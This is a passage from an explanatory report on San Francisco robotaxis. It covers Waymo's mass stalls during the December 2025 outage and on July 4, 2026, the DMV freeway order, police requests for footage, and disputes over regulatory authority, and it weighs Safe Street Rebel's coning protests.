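Waymo's later problems resemble the clusters of 2022 on a much larger scale. SFCTA had warned in October 2023 that a power cut, a cellular outage or a software failure could stop many cars at once during a disaster. It cited ten robotaxis that blocked traffic in North Beach on August 11, the day after the state's approval.

SFCTA reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes during the outage of December 20, 2025, which blacked out about 30% of San Francisco, until the company suspended service. That may overstate the number of cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials cited Waymo data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could have stopped several times. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the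 car in person. Waymo cars also blocked fire crews and an ambulance, and video from that day showed Muni buses stuck behind Waymo cars.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. The company told Bloomberg that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, and it promised a software update (*Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). Even so, 1,600 long stoppages is a lot compared with 7,000 successes. The outage also took down cellular networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), which made it harder for cars to reach remote staff for help.

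Another mass stall followed on July 4, 2026, this time because of crowds. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio after the fireworks, and some ran out of power and had to be towed. One with passengers inside drove over a lit firework, but nobody reported an injury. More than 100,000 people had come to the city for the fireworks, and the SFMTA apologized for its own transit failures that night, so Waymo was not the only cause of the gridlock.

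Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary to ask for stronger state rules. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to be required to prove their systems can handle large-scale incidents, share more information before, during and after major events, and provide a manual override that works. Lurie wrote that the overrides reportedly "did not work as designed" on July 4. The state's new override requirement had been due to take effect three days earlier. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies.

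In 2025, Lurie had welcomed Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars. But on July 28, 2026, he joined Congressman Kevin Mullin at a San Francisco fire station as Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from obstructing first responders and backing up intersections (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

### Freeways and floods in November 2026

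The DMV's freeway order against Waymo took effect on November 11, 2026. It concerned cars that drove into danger, as in the January 2023 trench incident, more than cars that stalled. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car slowing traffic. The DMV called the incursions "recurring" because it had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May.

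The DMV's order applies only to California freeways, so Waymo could still drive on San Francisco's streets. Waymo also paused freeway driving across the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 service areas. The DMV said its restriction would stay in place until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem.

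Later that month, Waymo cars backed up traffic on flooded streets in San Francisco. Lurie announced that Waymo had agreed to suspend service in the city ahead of more rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 am on November 23 and had no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, had told ABC7 San Francisco in July that keeping robotaxis off the road could work as a short-term solution for major events. He did not think it could be a permanent one, because an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital.

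## Surveillance, car dependence and control of the streets

Safe Street Rebel objected that robotaxis film the streets, add cars to them, and operate with a state agency's permission instead of the city's. These objections would apply even to a robotaxi that never stalled, so better software alone would not have satisfied the group.

### Police requests for robotaxi footage

The group argued that robotaxis record everyone they pass, that the companies keep the recordings, and that police can obtain them. On its web page, which Slashdot quotes, it warned of "a city-wide, moving network observing and analyzing everything".

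Nobody disputes that the cars carry cameras. Neuman's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Waymo's website lists up to 29 per car. There was also good evidence before the coning began that police were interested in the footage. IAPP's *San Francisco police obtain autonomous vehicle video footage* describes a police training document, obtained by Vice, in which officers were told the cars could be useful for collecting video. In Axios' *Self-driving cars could be potential crime witnesses* (2022), a police spokesman denied that the department used the cars to "surreptitiously surveil people", but would not say how often it had asked for footage.

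Bloomberg later found nine search warrants for Waymo footage in court records from San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, plus one for Cruise footage. The Star's *Eyes everywhere* (2023), which reprints the investigation, notes that more may be under seal. Police wanted the video for cases including burglaries, hit-and-runs, aggravated assaults and an attempted kidnapping.

In December 2021, San Francisco police were investigating the murder of Ahmed Yusufi, an Uber driver. Detectives noticed Waymo cars in surveillance footage, and a judge approved a warrant for hours of the cars' video from the morning of the shooting. Waymo handed it over, but its cars had not filmed the suspect's Dodge Charger, and prosecutors did not use the footage. The warrant kept police from browsing Waymo's recordings at will, but it still gave them hours of video of a street where most of the people on camera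 had nothing to do with the murder.

Waymo says it blurs faces and license plates before giving video to police, which would reduce the harm to bystanders. But in two San Francisco burglary cases, police mentioned the blurring in their warrants and asked for "a true and accurate depiction" of the recordings. Footage can also help people under suspicion. In Mesa, Arizona, in 2022, a teenager said a man had tried to force her into his vehicle as she was getting into a Waymo car. The detective found that the car's video contradicted her account and closed the case.

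Cruise and Waymo both described rules that let them give police video without a warrant, although IAPP reports that both claimed to require one. Cruise told Axios that it accepted subpoenas as well as warrants, and that it might share information voluntarily. Subpoenas generally don't require a judge to find probable cause. By 2023 Cruise's policy was to disclose data in response to legal process or to help someone in imminent danger. Waymo told Gizmodo that it required a valid legal request, "usually" a warrant, subpoena or court order (Gizmodo's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Revealed to Be Narcs*). But police had a warrant in every case that Bloomberg reviewed, according to a passage quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Self-Driving Cars Are Surveillance Cameras on Wheels*.

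In later cases, police had mixed success getting video from Waymo. In 2025, Los Angeles police posted Waymo footage of a hit-and-run on YouTube to ask for help identifying the driver (404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*). In San Francisco, a shoplifter got away in a Waymo car, and by the time investigators filed a warrant in April 2026, the company had erased all the video from inside it (Popular Science's *Police can’t find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo*). Police around Phoenix have had trouble getting video even when the car that was hit was Waymo's. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes 2023 crashes after which officers repeatedly asked for video and received none. Waymo cited privacy and its policy of generally requiring a warrant or court order. Two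 outside experts suspected that it was protecting itself from liability or embarrassment, but offered no proof.

In the case least like the others, Waymo itself contacted the police. In July 2026 it disabled a car in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, and reported two 15-year-old passengers who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns out of the car. Police said they had received a report of a "firearm" being shot from a moving vehicle. Schneier compared cameras in the cabin to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. Alessandro Acquisti of the MIT Sloan School of Management was more worried about consent, because passengers probably do not learn everything the company will do with the data. People on the sidewalk have even less chance to consent.

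The group was right that robotaxis film the public and that police use the footage. None of these cases involved police watching a live feed or searching the whole fleet's recordings, which would be a "moving network" at its worst. Ten known warrants was also a small number in 2023 compared with police use of Amazon's Ring doorbells, whose app had thousands of police agencies as subscribers. But much of the protection comes from the companies' own policies on blurring and deleting footage and contesting police requests, which they can change. Experts told Bloomberg that only comprehensive privacy legislation could stop overly broad police requests.

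### "All cars are bad"

The group's second argument applies even to a robotaxi that drives well. "We like to say that all cars are bad," its member told Disconnect, and said this was true no matter who or what was driving. The member thought San Francisco already gave cars too much space and money. The group wanted more pedestrian streets, protected bike lanes and transit lines, and it wanted transit to be free because the roads are free.

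This argument applies at least as much to private cars, which far outnumber robotaxis, so it does not by itself explain why anyone should cone a Waymo car rather than a private one. The group also targeted robotaxis because the state was about to let the companies expand, and the group had seen a similar expansion go wrong before.

Uber and Lyft had arrived about a decade earlier. The member said that they had promised less driving, lower emissions and fewer privately owned cars, that regulators had believed them, and that mostly the opposite had happened. According to the member, a 2020 SFCTA report found that Uber and Lyft had caused most of the city's new congestion, increased driving and emissions, and failed to reduce car ownership.

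The congestion finding most likely comes from *TNCs & Congestion*, which SFCTA published in 2018. It attributed about half of the growth in the city's congestion between 2010 and 2016 to Uber and Lyft, and most of the rest to growth in population and jobs. It also attributed a similar share of the growth in miles driven to the two companies. The member was therefore roughly right about traffic, although "the majority" overstates the share. The study was not about car ownership or emissions, so it doesn't support the rest of the claim.

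Robotaxis might do the same, because they share the two features of Uber and Lyft that matter most for congestion. They drive empty between passengers, and some of their passengers would otherwise have walked, cycled or taken the bus. Cruise and Waymo both used electric cars in San Francisco, which reduces exhaust emissions but not congestion.

Commenters on Slashdot made the opposing case, arguing that the driver is the largest expense in a taxi ride, so driverless rides could become cheap enough for some people to give up their own cars. One suggested that a few small electric robotaxis might cost less to run than a bus with few passengers. This is plausible, but low fares would also encourage extra trips and draw riders away from transit. Whether traffic falls depends on how many people give up a car and how much driving the robotaxis add.

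So far Waymo's fleet has been too small to affect citywide traffic as much as Uber and Lyft did. Waymo reports 82.4 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area through June 2026. The city's 2023 estimate of 6 million miles driven a day in San Francisco comes to about 2.2 billion a year. Even if Waymo had driven all its Bay Area miles inside the city in a single year, they would have been less than 4% of that total. This comparison is weak evidence about busy downtown streets at rush hour, where a few extra cars matter more, and it doesn't show whether Waymo's riders own fewer cars.

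The group asked for studies of this question, and San Francisco (2023) raised it in its September 2023 challenge to Cruise's approval. The city argued that an unrestricted fleet might have significant environmental effects and that the CPUC had broken state law by not reviewing them first.

### Who had power over the cars

Safe Street Rebel's third argument was that San Franciscans had never consented to robotaxis and had little power to refuse them. The member complained to Disconnect that the CPUC's commissioners are unelected and that a statewide body "gets to control what goes on in cities". Manissa Maharawal, an assistant professor at American University who has studied protests against the city's tech industry, similarly told NPR that companies keep trying out products in San Francisco "with very little input from anyone who lives here".

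The law did leave the city with little control in 2023, and it has changed since:

| Body | Powers in August 2023 | Powers added since |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Permits for driverless cars on public roads | Can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed when public safety requires it |
| CPUC | Permission to carry passengers and charge fares | Can receive the DMV's incident records, from July 2028 |
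| San Francisco | Parking tickets and formal objections | Police notices for moving violations and temporary emergency zones, from July 2026; lawsuits for civil penalties, from July 2028 |

Cruise relied on this division when San Francisco objected to its expansion. It replied that the DMV was responsible for the technical performance of its cars and the city for enforcing traffic law. But the city had no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation, so a complaint about dangerous driving could pass between three bodies without any of them acting on it.

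The CPUC's reasons for approving Cruise were largely procedural. *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), in the version prepared for the June 29 agenda, found that Cruise had met the requirements set by the commission's earlier decisions, including a DMV permit and a passenger safety plan that staff considered complete and reasonable. Staff decided that San Francisco's objections were not a proper protest, because a protest may not reopen an earlier commission order or rest purely on policy. The resolution acknowledged problems with public safety and data but left them for later rulemaking.

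On August 10, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma cast the only vote against approval, arguing that the commission did not know enough about how the cars affected first responders. John Reynolds, one of the three commissioners who voted in favor, had worked as a lawyer for Cruise. That gave critics reason to be suspicious, though it is not evidence that he voted improperly.

The public could comment on the decision but not veto it. Cruise's application drew 39 letters of support, from technology trade groups but also from merchants' associations, neighborhood centers and organizations of blind people. The CPUC heard hours of public comment before the vote. The member claimed that most San Franciscans were unhappy with robotaxis but cited no survey, and the 39 letters do not prove the opposite. Appointed regulators normally make decisions like this. California's elected governor appoints the commissioners,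 and few cities ask residents to approve each new kind of vehicle.

Still, San Franciscans had to live with the delays, while the commissioners answered to the whole state. In September 2023, Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, described "a 15-minute traffic delay" in return for a "massive" public benefit. The city replied that a delay that long could be dangerous for a fire crew and could disrupt a rail line for hours. Vogt may have been right about the benefit, but the group complained that San Franciscans did not get to decide whether it was worth the delay.

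### The city wanted limits, not a ban

The member described local officials as allies and told Disconnect that the fire and police chiefs and the SFMTA were on record as opposing robotaxis. That overstates how far the city agreed with the group. Even the fire chief did not oppose the technology itself, and the city told the CPUC that it still hoped automated driving would make the streets safer.

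Safe Street Rebel and the city cited many of the same incidents, including the blocked buses and the encounters with fire crews. Safe Street Rebel, which did not want the cars at all, used the incidents as further evidence against them, while the city used them to argue for expanding in stages. The city asked the CPUC to keep Cruise's paid driverless service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only by set amounts. It also wanted new measures of whether the cars were ready, and at least 30 days for the public to review the data before any expansion. The California Transit Association and the Los Angeles Department of Transportation also wanted limits on expansion.

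The CPUC imposed none of these limits. On September 11 the city asked the commission to rehear the Cruise decision and filed a similar request about Waymo. The city objected to the missing environmental review, and argued that the commission's process was too informal to gather proper evidence and that the commission had failed in its legal duty to protect the public. It also repeated an earlier request to suspend the approvals.

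The challenge did not stop the expansion. Cruise lost its driverless permit six weeks later for other reasons, which made the dispute over Cruise largely moot. San Francisco took the Waymo approval to court in December 2023, but Waymo kept its permission and continued to grow.

### The group's demands and the rules since 2023

Safe Street Rebel opposed robotaxis outright, but its published demands were mostly for better regulation and overlapped with the city's. The state has since partly met some of these demands.

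The clearest change is in traffic enforcement. In 2023, police who saw a driverless car run a red light had no driver to cite. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* reproduces the law, under which the notice identifies the car, the alleged violation, and when and where it happened. The manufacturer must normally send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours and may contest it.

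A notice is weaker than an ordinary ticket in one respect, because the section sets no fine. The section also states that a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. But The Washington Times reports that the DMV will investigate and can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if the company does not fix the problem. Losing a permit would hurt a company far more than a fine, though one missed red light is unlikely to lead to that.

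San Francisco could always ticket robotaxis for parking, since a parking ticket does not need a driver. The city gave Waymo 8,309 tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. The fines totaled $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. The number of tickets rose from 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026, so the fines do not seem to have discouraged Waymo much, although a growing fleet could also explain the increase.

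A state law called SB 1246 will give cities more power over robotaxi companies when it takes effect on July 1, 2028. City attorneys will be able to sue the companies for certain violations, and the penalties will go to the city, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for blocking emergency responders at $10,000. A San Francisco supervisor had called for fines in July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco.

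The demand for unredacted safety data has had a more limited response. The California DMV adopted rules in April 2026 that require companies to report miles traveled, system failures, hard braking and "vehicle immobilizations", which should capture many of the stops that the city had to learn about from 911 calls. SB 1246 adds quarterly data on obstructions and on how quickly staff reach a stuck car. But the bill only requires the DMV to publish summary statistics, while the group wanted the companies' full data.

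The group's complaint about Cruise's wheelchair access was accurate. San Francisco noted in its rehearing request that the CPUC did not require Cruise to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles or meet any other accessibility standard. But not all disabled people opposed the cars. The United Spinal Association and the National Federation of the Blind supported Cruise's expansion. Others told the commission they were interested in using robotaxis but worried about the lack of accessibility rules and whether the cars would recognize disabled pedestrians. Many of them wanted robotaxis they could use, which is hard to reconcile with the group's wish for fewer cars of any kind.

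### Does coning cause the same harm?

The most obvious objection to coning is that it creates the problem the group complained about. A robotaxi stopped by a traffic cone delays a bus behind it as much as one stopped by a software fault. Cruise and the SFMTA both raised versions of this objection.

Safe Street Rebel defended the disruption by citing its rules for limiting it and the purpose it served. A member told Disconnect that most people did not know the California Public Utilities Commission was about to vote, and that cones were easy to find and made for a striking protest. The group hoped to tell the public about the hearing while people could still influence it.

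Coning drew attention, but the rules could not keep it from disrupting other people on the road. In August 2023, Cruise told the CPUC that its staff had taken an average of 14 minutes to retrieve a stuck car, over 177 cases. City officials did not know whether Cruise measured that time from when the car stopped or from when it decided to send someone. A passerby could remove a cone much sooner, but if nobody did, a coned car could block a travel lane for about as long as one that had broken down on its own.
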